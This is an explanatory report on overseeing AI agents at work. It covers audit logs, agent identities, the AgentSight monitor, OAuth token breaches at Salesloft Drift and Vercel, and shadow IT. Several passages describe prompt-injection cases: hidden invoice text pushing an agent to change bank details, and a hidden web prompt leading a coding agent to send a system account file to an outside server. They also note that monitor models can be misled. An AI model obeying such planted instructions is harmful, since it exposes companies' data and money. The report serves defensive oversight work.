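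A Guardian Agent could in principle catch a bad choice without a rule written for that exact case. If the clerk asked the invoice agent to enter totals and query mismatches, a request to change an account number would fall outside the job, whether hidden text or confusion between two suppliers caused it. But if the guardian reads the invoice, the hidden text might mislead it too. If it reads only the clerk's instruction and the tool request, it is harder to mislead but has less information. Either way, it cannot tell whether Harlow Paper has changed banks, so somebody would still have to call the supplier on a number the company already had.

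## Do the logs show what an agent did and on whose behalf?

Logs can usually show what happened to a file and under which account, but often not whether the employee or an agent did it. To find out what the employee asked the agent to do, an investigator normally needs the agent's transcript, which may be easy to alter or lose.

Suppose the analyst in the accounts department asks Claude Code to clear out duplicate price lists from a folder that the laptop synchronises with the company's online storage. At 14:07 the agent deletes two files. One is a duplicate, but the other, which has almost the same name, is the only copy of the price list that Harlow Paper signed in March. When somebody needs it on Friday, the analyst truthfully denies deleting it.

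### Three records of one deletion

Endpoint security software on the laptop may have recorded that Claude Code started a command shell and that the shell deleted the file under the analyst's account. This is good evidence that an agent was involved. But the entry would look the same whether the analyst told Claude Code to delete that exact file or Claude Code chose to delete it on its own.

The synchronisation program on the laptop passed the deletion on to the online storage service, which recorded the analyst's account, the file and the time in its own audit log. Claude Code never contacted the service, and nothing in this log shows that an agent was involved.

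The third record is the transcript that the agent's software keeps of each session. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, describes how investigators can often trace a user's request through the model's replies to a tool call and its result. In this case, they would find the analyst's instruction, the list of file names the agent read, and the command that deleted both files.

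| | Device log | Cloud audit log | Agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account | The analyst's | The analyst's | Usually clear from whose session it is |
| Program | A shell that Claude Code started | At most, the synchronisation program | Claude Code, with the command it ran |
| The analyst's instruction | No | No | Yes |
| What the agent had read | Perhaps which files it opened | No | Yes, as its tools returned it |
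| Who writes the record | The security software | The storage service | The agent's own software |

The OpenClaw study sorts actions by how much the agent decided. The user may have directly instructed the action, the agent may have inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, or the agent may have started it on its own. Sometimes there is too little evidence to tell. The lost price list is a case of ambiguous instruction, because the analyst asked the agent to remove duplicates and the agent decided which files were duplicates. If a scheduled job had deleted the list, the agent's run history would show the deletion with no user message before it.

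An investigator can learn the most from the transcript but also has the most reason to check it, because the agent's own software produces it, often in a folder that the employee can edit. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that would sign every request an agent makes to an online service and keep its own record of each. For an email or a payment, that record would be much stronger evidence than the transcript. For a local act such as editing a file, the component would have to rely on a report from the agent's software, and the proposal labels such entries as based on those reports.

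### Why the agent looks like the employee

With delegated access, an agent uses the employee's credentials, so an online service would normally record only the employee. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that the agent's action is then indistinguishable from the employee's "in every downstream log". This is a fair description of the service's log, but it is probably too strong for a local agent, since the device log may show which program started which. For an agent that runs in the cloud, there may be no device log to check.

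Some companies have several agents share one service account. The log then shows that a program acted, but not which agent it was or on whose behalf it acted.

A better credential would name both parties, as Microsoft's token for some cloud agents does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this for agents in general and notes that a common token format, the JSON Web Token, already has a field for the agent, called "act" (for "actor"). If the storage service copied that field into its log, the entry could show that a particular agent deleted the price list on the analyst's behalf. Every service the agent uses would have to do the same, because the second name would be lost at the first service that didn't record it.

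Responsibility is harder to trace when agents start other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses the example of a deleted file. Agent A asks Agent B to delete it, Agent B does so, and it is unclear who is accountable. The book recommends logging every such request with the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. Its sample log format also includes one number for the whole job and another for the task that led to the logged one, so an investigator could trace the deletion back to the analyst.

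Without such numbers, the link may be impossible to restore later. Suppose the analyst gave Claude Code one job on Monday and another on Tuesday, and a helper agent deleted the price list on Thursday. The log entry might fit either job. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues formally that ordinary audit logs don't contain enough information to reconstruct who passed authority to whom. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for following a request through several programs, can carry an identifier for the delegation but doesn't define one, so the makers of all the programs involved would have to agree on it.

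### Where the 68% figure comes from

Discussions of this problem often cite a finding that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. For instance, *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) uses it to argue that agents need their own identities, and credits the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The Alliance announced the finding in a press release of 24 March, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), after an online survey in January that received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

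The finding in the full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), is narrower than the headline. 32% of organisations said they could "very clearly" distinguish the two. The 68% is everyone else, so it may include companies that can distinguish them fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, although only 25% agreed strongly.

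With 228 responses, sampling error alone would be about six percentage points either way if the sample were random, and an online survey of professionals may not be. The survey also recorded what respondents believe, without testing whether they could identify an agent in a log.

The answers about accounts are more useful because respondents could look them up. Baron reports that 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% use shared service accounts, and 36% give an agent a dedicated identity. Organisations could give more than one answer, and a company that does all three would have good records for some of its agents and poor ones for the rest.

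### Giving the agent its own name

An agent identity changes the record because the agent signs in as itself. Microsoft's version is Entra Agent ID, and Okta, a competing seller of corporate sign-in systems, offers Okta for AI Agents. AI Era's *Microsoft Agent 365 (with Entra Agent ID)*, a third-party comparison, dates the general release of Okta's product to 30 April 2026 and Microsoft's to 1 May. Okta's product writes agents' activity to the Okta System Log, so a company that uses both providers may have to search in two places.

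In Microsoft's audit log, accounts have a property called agentType. The value "notAgentic" means a person or an ordinary program. According to Microsoft, other values mark an agent, its template, or a user account that an agent operates. The log also gives the template's number, so if an agent made from a faulty template deletes the wrong file, an administrator can look up the other agents made from it.

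Agents' sign-ins may appear in any of Microsoft's four sign-in logs, because some agents use a person's permissions and others use their own. An administrator who searches only the log of user sign-ins could miss agent sign-ins recorded in the others, though the admin centre has a filter for agents. When a company copies its logs into another system, Microsoft doesn't return the value that marks an agent's user account unless the copying program sends a particular header with its request.

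These logs cover sign-ins and changes to the directory, such as the creation of an agent. They could show that an agent signed in at 14:05, but if it deleted a file two minutes later, the deletion would be in the storage service's log. To connect the two events, an investigator needs the agent's identity in both logs.

Entra also attaches a person to each agent. As Microsoft defines the roles, an owner manages the technical settings, and a sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides how long the company keeps it. Only the sponsor is required. Microsoft explains in its guidance that without named people, nobody is accountable when an agent gathers too many permissions or misbehaves during a security incident.

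A sponsor can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, according to EntraDiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This division of power is sensible because a head of accounts who sees an agent deleting price lists can disable it without calling IT, and someone with technical responsibility then has to decide whether it is safe to restart.

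However, the recorded sponsor may not be the most useful person to name. Simform, a software company that builds such agents, points out that the sponsor is by default whoever created the agent. That could be a contractor who has never worked in accounts. Microsoft has added templates that automatically transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, so the recorded sponsor should at least be someone who still works there.

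An agent may also act for someone other than its sponsor. If 40 people use one invoice agent, all its actions have the same sponsor. To find out who asked it to tidy the price lists, the investigator needs the user's name in the log entry or the transcript.

### Agents without an identity

Until recently, Microsoft's agent identities were mainly useful for agents built on its own platforms. In November 2026, Microsoft said that agents from connected platforms would automatically receive an Entra Agent ID. These platforms include Amazon AgentCore, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, OpenAI, SAP and ServiceNow. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December.

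This leaves out agents on platforms that the company hasn't connected. It can also leave out some agents that the company has registered, so the logs may not name every agent in the registry. EntraDiff's *Service Dependencies* (2026) shows that in May Microsoft's documentation had a separate article on "registry-only agents", which appear in the registry but have no identity in Entra.

Local agents are the largest gap because they ordinarily run as their user. Microsoft (2025) announced an Agent ID for Windows, separate from the user's ID, that is meant to make every action of an agent auditable. Microsoft introduced the ID with agent workspaces, so a program that runs in the analyst's own session, such as the home-made script, would probably not get one. The agent-specific controls that Microsoft announced in November 2026 may narrow this gap.

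Most agents still sign in either as the user or as the application that hosts them, according to the abstract of *Whose Identity Is It Anyway?*, a talk at the Techorama conference in October 2026. The abstract gives no count, but the account practices in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey support the claim.

### Joining what the model wrote to what the computer did

Even a perfect identity system wouldn't show why the agent deleted the price list. To find out, an investigator has to match the file deletions in the device log with the instructions in the log of the model's traffic, because neither log contains both. This is slow if the agent ran hundreds of commands.

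*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system that does the matching automatically. The system uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of an operating system. It collects the text that passes between the agent and its model, reading it inside the agent's encryption library, where the text isn't encrypted. It also collects system events such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to a server. It works without the agent's cooperation or any changes to the agent by its maker.

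AgentSight then links the streams in three ways:

- It follows which program started which, so it can attribute a shell's actions to the agent that launched the shell.
- It looks for events that closely follow a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It searches the system events for file names, web addresses and commands that also appear in the model's reply.

For the price list, this would link the model's request to delete two named files to the shell that started a moment later and the two deletions that followed. A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the actions make sense for the task.

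In one trial, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file listing the computer's accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the sequence a high attack score because sending the file had nothing to do with building the program.

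That is a single attack, which Zheng and colleagues designed themselves. They also showed the system diagnosing an agent stuck in a loop and a team of six agents interfering with each other, but they didn't measure how often it raises false alarms or misses attacks. Hidden instructions could also mislead the second model, just as they could mislead a Guardian Agent.

They did measure the delay. They ran Claude Code on a Linux server three times with AgentSight and three times without it, on each of three jobs:

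| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | 127.98 seconds | 132.33 seconds | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 seconds | 23.64 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 seconds | 92.72 seconds | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, and the longest delay was just over four seconds, which few employees would notice. With only three runs per job, some of the difference could be due to chance, and the figures don't include the price of the second model's analysis.

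AgentSight would be less useful for an agent whose tools run elsewhere. If Claude Code asked a remote MCP server to delete the price list from online storage, the laptop's operating system would register a connection to the server but no deletion. AgentSight would still record the model's request, which the investigator could compare with the storage service's log.

The system also records what the model wrote, but that doesn't always explain why it acted, so investigators should treat the model's explanations as cautiously as any other self-report by an agent.

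### Whether anything is missing

Investigators often infer from a missing log entry that something didn't happen, which is safe only if the log is complete. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log could omit access to files until Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025, and Microsoft reportedly didn't notify customers. A company investigating a leak from before that date therefore can't rely on a missing entry to show that Copilot didn't access a file.

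According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), before a company can truthfully say that it logs every external action, it must compare the agent's log with an independent record that every such action must reach, checking each for entries missing from the other. If the agent's log contains 40 deletions and the storage service's log contains 41 from the same session, the agent's log is missing one. If the numbers are reversed, the agent may have reported a deletion that failed.

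Each entry also needs to record the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* criticises one list of minimum fields for requiring the action but not these details. An entry that met that standard could show that an agent sent an email at 14:07 but not whether it went to the analyst's manager or to Harlow Paper.

Signatures can reveal later changes to a log. In the *Agent Authenticator* design, each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator can still switch the component off, but this would leave a visible gap in the signed signal it regularly sends. *Agent Authenticator* therefore calls the design tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

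Agent makers' own exports can also have gaps. Anthropic offers companies a Compliance API, which lets other software collect records of what their employees do with Claude. But in early 2026 Anthropic warned on its help pages that activity in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, didn't appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. (Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a different product.) A company could therefore have exported all its employees' Claude chats without getting any record of what Cowork did to their files.

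Log coverage can change with any update, so a company should test it for each agent it approves. An administrator can have the agent create, edit and delete ten marked files and send a message to a test mailbox, then check that the maker's log export includes all of those actions. The test should cover each way of running the product, because a maker may log its cloud agent but not the desktop version. If the export leaves out an agent, the company has to rely on device logs and the records of the services the agent uses, or keep that agent away from work the company may need to investigate.

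### Keeping records without watching everyone

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. This applies only to logs that the company controls, and other law, mainly data protection law, can set a different period. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and the evaluation of workers.

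An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, but one that files invoices probably isn't. The company would therefore be keeping logs for most of the accounts department's agents for its own purposes, not because Article 26 requires it.

The logs also contain personal data about employees. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, may collect only what its purpose requires, and may not keep it longer than necessary. A list of deleted files reveals little about an employee, but a transcript contains everything they typed to the agent, which may include a complaint about a manager or a request to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment. A system like AgentSight would collect all of this by design.

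In some countries employees also have a say in whether the company may collect agents' transcripts. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this right to systems capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop employees from using ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts whose records the employer couldn't see. An employer can see the agent transcripts it collects, so it would normally need the works council's agreement before collecting them.

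Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Using AI to search the logs for faulty agents may be unobjectionable, but software that also scores how well each employee works could itself be a high-risk system.

Separate agent identities make the conflict easier to manage, because the company can log its agents in detail without logging everything employees do themselves. The conflict remains because an agent's log still shows what the analyst was working on and when.

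*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a record that links the request, the permissions, the tool call and the data involved, but stays small enough to protect privacy. Different people would see different parts. A developer might need the full sequence of steps and errors, while an outsider such as Harlow Paper would see only the action that affected it and how to seek a remedy.

A company could apply this by keeping tool calls for six months and full transcripts for 30 days, and letting investigators open a transcript only after an incident, with a works council member present. But if nobody noticed the price list was gone until the sixth week, the company could still show that Claude Code had deleted it, but would no longer have the transcript with the analyst's instruction.

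## Which agents work outside the reach of device management?

Device management can't control an agent that runs on a personal computer, on a provider's servers or inside a business application, or an outside service that already has permission to use a company account. (An unsupported agent on a managed laptop is a separate problem, because the company controls the laptop.) The company can still restrict agents outside device management through the accounts and data they need. This works much better if an agent has to pass a check every time it uses company data than if it passed one only when an employee connected it months ago.

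### Personal and contractors' devices

Suppose the analyst in the accounts department has Claude Code on a home computer as well as the office laptop, and a contractor helping with the year-end accounts brings a laptop with another agent on it. Neither the home computer nor the contractor's laptop is enrolled with the company. Microsoft's new controls on unapproved agents, as Burgerhout describes them, start from managed devices, so they wouldn't detect the agents on those two machines.

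The company can still block both machines. A Conditional Access rule that admits only compliant devices keeps unenrolled computers out of company email and files, whatever agents they have. But the contractor needs those files to do the job, so the company would have to enrol the contractor's laptop, lend another one or make an exception.

A company could also give a contractor a cloud PC, which the contractor would use through a window on their own laptop. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) recommends this for contractors who bring their own devices. It quotes Telefónica Deutschland, a phone company that sells through about 13,000 operators at franchises and other partners. Telefónica delivers its retail apps to them from the cloud and says that no customer data is on any PC's hard drive.

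The company can manage the cloud PC like an office laptop, but it still doesn't know which agents are on the contractor's own machine. An agent there may be able to read whatever is on the screen, unless the company blocks screen capture. The October update in Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 365* (2026) includes controls on "redirection", the sharing of things like the clipboard and drives between the two machines. These controls make it harder to copy files out.

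Once data is on an unmanaged computer, the company can't see what happens to it or get it back. A contract can require the contractor to name the agents they use, keep the company's data out of any others and report any incident. That gives the company a remedy if it discovers a breach, but doesn't help it discover one.

### Agents on a provider's servers

The analyst could also give work to an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers. Defender then has no process to watch and Intune has no program to restrict, even if the analyst started the job from a managed laptop.

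How much the company can see depends mostly on who holds the subscription. A business subscription normally comes with an administrator's console, and the company can negotiate terms. If the analyst uses a private account, the company has neither, and may see little beyond what the agent does in company accounts.

Even with business subscriptions, information about agents is scattered across platforms. Microsoft points out that a sales team might build agents in Salesforce, a data team in Databricks and developers in Amazon Bedrock, and that each platform may have its own console and record of agents. The Agent 365 registry can combine these records, though the level of detail varies.

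Stopping a hosted agent can mean shutting it down or revoking its access. In May, Microsoft said administrators would soon be able to use Agent 365 to start, stop and delete agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms. In November, it said they could revoke the access of an agent that has an identity in Entra. Revoking an invoice agent's access would lock it out of systems that rely on Entra, but it could keep running, work on invoices it had already copied, and use any system for which it had separate credentials.

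The company needs the provider's logs to reconstruct what a hosted agent did. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps them and who may see them, because after an incident the provider may already have deleted the relevant entries or have legal reasons to say little.

### Agents inside approved software

A company can acquire agents without installing anything, because suppliers add them to software it approved years ago. For example, Salesloft makes software for sales teams, and by September 2025 its *Trust Center* mentioned agents that research accounts and people, personalise emails, identify likely buyers and summarise deals.

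That month, Salesloft told customers that its agents would keep working with the data it had already copied from Salesforce, where many of those customers keep their sales records. Salesforce had disconnected Salesloft as a precaution during a security incident. The copied data was convenient for the sales teams, but the case suggests that an administrator may not be able to stop an agent by cutting a connection.

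Suppliers also pass data to other suppliers. Salesloft announced that Ada Chatbot would become a subprocessor on 20 March 2026 and 1Mind on 30 May. A subprocessor handles customers' data on a supplier's behalf. The General Data Protection Regulation requires suppliers to announce new subprocessors beforehand and give customers a chance to object. An administrator may therefore learn more about new agents from these notices than from any device management tool, if whoever receives them passes them on.

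Employees can build agents inside approved software too. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, Defender finds all the custom agents a company's staff have made in Copilot Studio and helps identify badly configured ones. Someone has to turn this feature on in both Defender and the admin centre for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio. The feature doesn't cover agents in, say, the company's accounting package, so the administrator needs the supplier's console for those.

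The supplier also decides which controls exist. Some applications may let an administrator turn off an agent for the accounts department only, while others may offer one switch for the whole company or none. A company can ask for such a switch much more easily before renewing its contract than during an incident.

### How one click gives an outside agent lasting access

Suppose the analyst signs up for an outside agent that reads supplier emails and chases late replies. The analyst never gives it a password. Instead, the agent's provider uses OAuth, a standard that allows one service to use an account on another. The process described by Google works roughly like this:

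1. The analyst clicks "connect" on the agent's website, which opens Google's sign-in page.
2. The analyst signs in and sees the permissions that the agent wants, such as reading and sending email. The company's sign-in rules can check the analyst's identity and device at this point.
3. The analyst clicks "allow". The provider's servers receive an access token, which usually works for about an hour, and a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens.
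4. The agent sends the access token to the mail service with each request and gets the analyst's email in return.
5. When the access token expires, the provider's servers use the refresh token to get another. The analyst doesn't have to do anything.

After step 3, the agent no longer depends on the analyst's laptop. If the company wiped the laptop, the agent could still read the mailbox from the provider's servers.

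Signing out doesn't end the agent's access either. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the refresh token no longer depends on the browser session where the user granted it. The provider can keep using the token until, for example, the user revokes the app's access or six months pass without use, a limit that an agent checking email every morning will never reach.

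A password change cancels the tokens of some apps, such as those with access to Gmail. Both access tokens and refresh tokens stop working (Google, *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*). Revoking the app's access directly is more reliable, and either the user or an administrator can do it, according to Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*.

Companies can also prevent employees from granting this access. Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* says that under the default for new customers, employees can't let an outside app read their files, email, calendars or chats without an administrator's approval. Six mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, are exempt.

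Older Microsoft customers may have looser consent rules than newer ones. Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's notice of a stricter default for files and sites. That default didn't apply to companies that had customised their consent settings. A stricter rule also applies only to new requests, so an administrator has to review existing permissions separately.

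Microsoft says an employee can't give an app access to another user's information. But permission to read every file the employee can open may include hundreds of documents that colleagues have shared with them.

Some outside apps sign in as themselves instead of using an employee's permissions. Microsoft has a version of Conditional Access for app identities, which can block an app that signs in from an unexpected place or shows signs of risk. It covers only the customer's own apps, and Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* lists outside suppliers' apps as "out of scope". App identities also can't complete a second identity check, and many companies have no process for retiring them. The security firm Compass Security warns that customers can't directly control how well a supplier protects such an app.

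These grants are easy to find because the company's sign-in service lists connected apps and their permissions. An administrator could review the list every quarter and remove apps that nobody can justify. But the list doesn't show which apps contain agents, and an app that only displayed calendars when the company approved it may have gained an agent since.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a Salesloft product that puts a chatbot on companies' websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, so its systems held OAuth tokens for those accounts.

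Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, mainly to find passwords and access keys for other systems.

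In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google that the attacker took large volumes of data from "numerous" companies. The attacker also got into the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift. The breach didn't involve a flaw in Salesforce itself. BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift* gives the most common estimate of how many organizations were affected, but neither Salesloft nor Google includes that figure in its account.

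Device management at the affected companies couldn't have prevented the theft, because the stolen tokens worked without the companies' devices. No AI agent misbehaved in this case, but an outside agent needs the same kind of token, often with permission to change records as well as read them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's OAuth tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known theft from Salesforce. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, and they had to revoke those themselves. The attacker had already stopped by the time Workday, a maker of personnel software, disconnected Drift. Workday did so after it received notice on 23 August, according to the tracker *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*.

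Larsen and colleagues note that the logs survived, so customers could still reconstruct much of what the attacker took. Salesloft also published the network addresses that Drift normally used and told customers to treat any Drift connection from elsewhere as suspect. A customer that had already restricted Drift to connecting from those addresses might have blocked the use of the stolen tokens. Clari, which has since combined with Salesloft, now recommends such a restriction for its own connection to Salesforce.

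How the attacker got into the GitHub account is still unclear. CyberScoop, a trade publication, pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained it, and Mandiant's final summary doesn't either.

### Vercel, April 2026

The breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, started with an AI agent product that one employee had connected to a work account. The product was Context.ai's AI Office Suite, launched in June 2025, whose agents could make documents and act in a user's other apps. Context.ai says in its *Security Update* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

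In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its systems on Amazon's cloud. It hired investigators, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down. It did not learn until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and seemed to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February.

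Vercel (2026) confirms that the breach began at Context.ai. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then read settings where Vercel's customers store things like passwords and access keys. Settings that customers marked as sensitive had stronger protection. Vercel says the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers and that a wider search found a small number of other affected accounts, but it gives no total. It closed the incident on 16 October.

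The two companies emphasise different causes. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention those settings, and Context.ai has an obvious interest in saying so. If Context.ai is right, requiring an administrator's approval would have made someone else look at the request before the agent had any access.

Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, so it had no contract under which it could have demanded security standards or a prompt warning. A supplier that treats a user as an individual consumer may not realise that the account belongs to a company with thousands of customers.

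Vercel warned that the theft from Context.ai might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. It published the app's identifier and urged Google Workspace administrators to check whether anyone in their company had connected it. That check is quick, but an administrator who reviewed connected apps regularly might have removed this one before the attack.

### Giving agents a company computer

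A company can bring some of this work back under management by giving agents computers that it controls. This arrangement also suits older business applications that other programs can operate only by clicking and typing on the screen.

Microsoft's *Introduction Windows 365 for Agents* describes a pool of cloud PCs that agents check out for a task and then return. The machines run in Microsoft's own cloud subscription, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), while the customer manages them through Intune. For the invoice agent, a session as set out in Microsoft's *Security overview* would work like this:

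1. An administrator creates the pool and chooses which agents may use it.
2. The invoice agent reserves a cloud PC and signs in with its own account. Conditional Access can refuse the agent if the cloud PC doesn't meet the company's standards.
3. The agent enters the invoices in the accounting program. Intune's security settings apply, the company can run Defender and data loss prevention, and a person can watch.
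4. When the agent finishes, the system destroys its credentials and resets the cloud PC.

According to Microsoft's *Identity security*, the agent never uses an employee's credentials, and administrators can trace a job from the employee's prompt to the agent's actions. That would fill several gaps in an ordinary laptop's records, though this is the vendor's description, not a test result.

Windows 365 for Agents became generally available in the week of 1 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new* (2026). Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents* gives the launch price as $0.40 per hour of use, or $5 a month plus usage for a machine that is always available. At the hourly rate, an invoice agent that worked two hours a day for 21 days would cost about $17 a month, excluding the cost of the model.

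The protection covers only work that agents do on the cloud PC. It wouldn't have helped with Drift or Context.ai, whose tokens gave direct access to customers' accounts. Even an agent that uses a cloud PC may use other tools, since Microsoft offers the cloud PC to agents as an MCP tool. If the invoice agent typed the invoices on the cloud PC but sent email through a separate mail tool, Intune's settings would apply only to the typing.

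Resetting the machine removes leftover passwords and any malicious software, but it probably also removes files that an investigator would want, so the company depends on logs stored elsewhere. In November, Microsoft announced a private preview of persistent cloud PCs for long-running jobs. These would presumably keep more evidence, but also more of whatever an attacker had left behind. Microsoft also began a preview that lets agents on cloud PCs use applications on a company's own servers, which makes the agents more useful but increases the damage they could do.

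The table shows how a company that hasn't moved the work to cloud PCs can use sign-in rules, permission reviews, contracts and logs to oversee each kind of agent.

| Where the agent works | Find | Limit | Stop | Reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal or contractor's device | Sign-ins from the device, but not the agents on it | Refuse unmanaged devices | Block the person's access; the agent can keep running with copied data | Logs of company accounts, but nothing from the device unless its owner cooperates |
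| Provider's servers | Agents on business subscriptions; few on private accounts | Permissions in company accounts and the provider's settings | The provider's controls, or revoked access; copied data remains | The provider's logs, as far as the contract and product allow |
| Inside approved software | The supplier's console and notices; a Defender preview for Copilot Studio | The supplier's settings for features and roles | The supplier's off switch, if there is one | The application's log, if it distinguishes agents from users |
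| Outside service with standing permission | The list of connected apps, but not which ones contain agents | Administrator approval, narrower permissions and, on some services, address limits | Revoked tokens and keys; copied data remains | The account's log of what the service did, but not who or what directed it |

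## What does the record of shadow IT predict?

Employees will probably use more unapproved agents than their IT department expects, and forbidding the agents won't be enough to prevent it. The same was true of earlier shadow IT, technology that employees use for work without the IT department's approval or knowledge. That record is less useful for predicting the damage from agents, because earlier shadow IT mostly stored information or passed it on, while an agent can act on it.

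### Spreadsheets, cloud services and chatbots

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. It let accounts departments do calculations they would otherwise have had to request from the staff who ran the company's central computer. Over time, departments built budgeting, pricing and stock systems out of spreadsheets, often without telling IT.

Nobody could easily count these systems, because a spreadsheet doesn't need to contact a server, but researchers could check some of them for errors. Raymond Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii, collected audits of spreadsheets in real use and found that roughly nine in ten contained errors. The audits didn't separate unapproved spreadsheets from approved ones, so they mainly show what happens when people write software that nobody else tests.

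Cloud services are easier to count because using them produces network traffic. The best-known count is in Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, from 2015. At the time, Cisco was selling a service that found out which cloud services a company used. Its figures came from large customers of that service in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, whose networks had millions of users. IT departments estimated how many cloud services their companies used, and Cisco compared the estimates with records from software that, according to CIO Dive, tracked activity on the customers' network and security devices.

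Cisco published a second count at the end of the year in *Shadow IT Rampant, Pervasive, and Explosive*. The ratios in the table are calculated from the averages in that count.

| 2015 | IT departments' average estimate | Cisco's average count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 51 | 730 | 14 |
| End of year | 91 | 1,220 | 13 |

The ratio between Cisco's averages fell slightly, although Cisco had predicted that it would reach 20 by the end of the year and advertised the second result as "up to 25 times". IT departments' estimates nearly doubled, but the number of services they didn't know about rose from 679 to 1,129.

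These figures probably exaggerate how little IT departments knew. According to Channel Insider's *Businesses Underestimate Shadow IT, Cisco Warns*, the departments' estimates covered services for business purposes, such as Salesforce and the payroll provider ADP. A count from network traffic could also include a website that one person used once to convert a PDF. Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester Research, said his own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30% or 40%. Cisco's averages imply that IT didn't know about more than 90% of services, though Cser may not have been estimating the same share.

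Even with a generous allowance for this, the gap was large. Constellation Research's *Cisco Targets Shadow IT with Cloud Consumption As a Service* reports that staff at CityMD, a chain of urgent care clinics around New York, used more than 500 cloud services when IT officially supported 15 or 20. Cisco also found shadow IT at companies that blocked internet traffic. Cisco's *The Shadow IT Dilemma* cites research in which 83% of IT staff themselves admitted using unapproved software or services.

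Chatbots then made shadow IT even easier to start, because anyone with a browser could use one. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), using data from the browser security company LayerX, estimates that about 18% of enterprise users write AI prompts in a given week, including prompts to approved chatbots. Half of users had 12 conversations or fewer, while the most active 5% had at least 144 each. An administrator who wants to know what employees need from AI would learn most by talking to that 5%.

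Unapproved AI tools also tend to stay in use. Reco, which sells security software for AI agents, studied its own customers in 2025 and found that such tools remained in use for more than 400 days on average, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises*. After a year, other people's work may depend on a tool that IT doesn't know about.

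### Why employees do it, and what happens next

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 studies published between 2000 and 2018. It uses "shadow IT" only for systems that a department runs without IT's knowledge or agreement, and "business-managed IT" for systems that a department runs openly.

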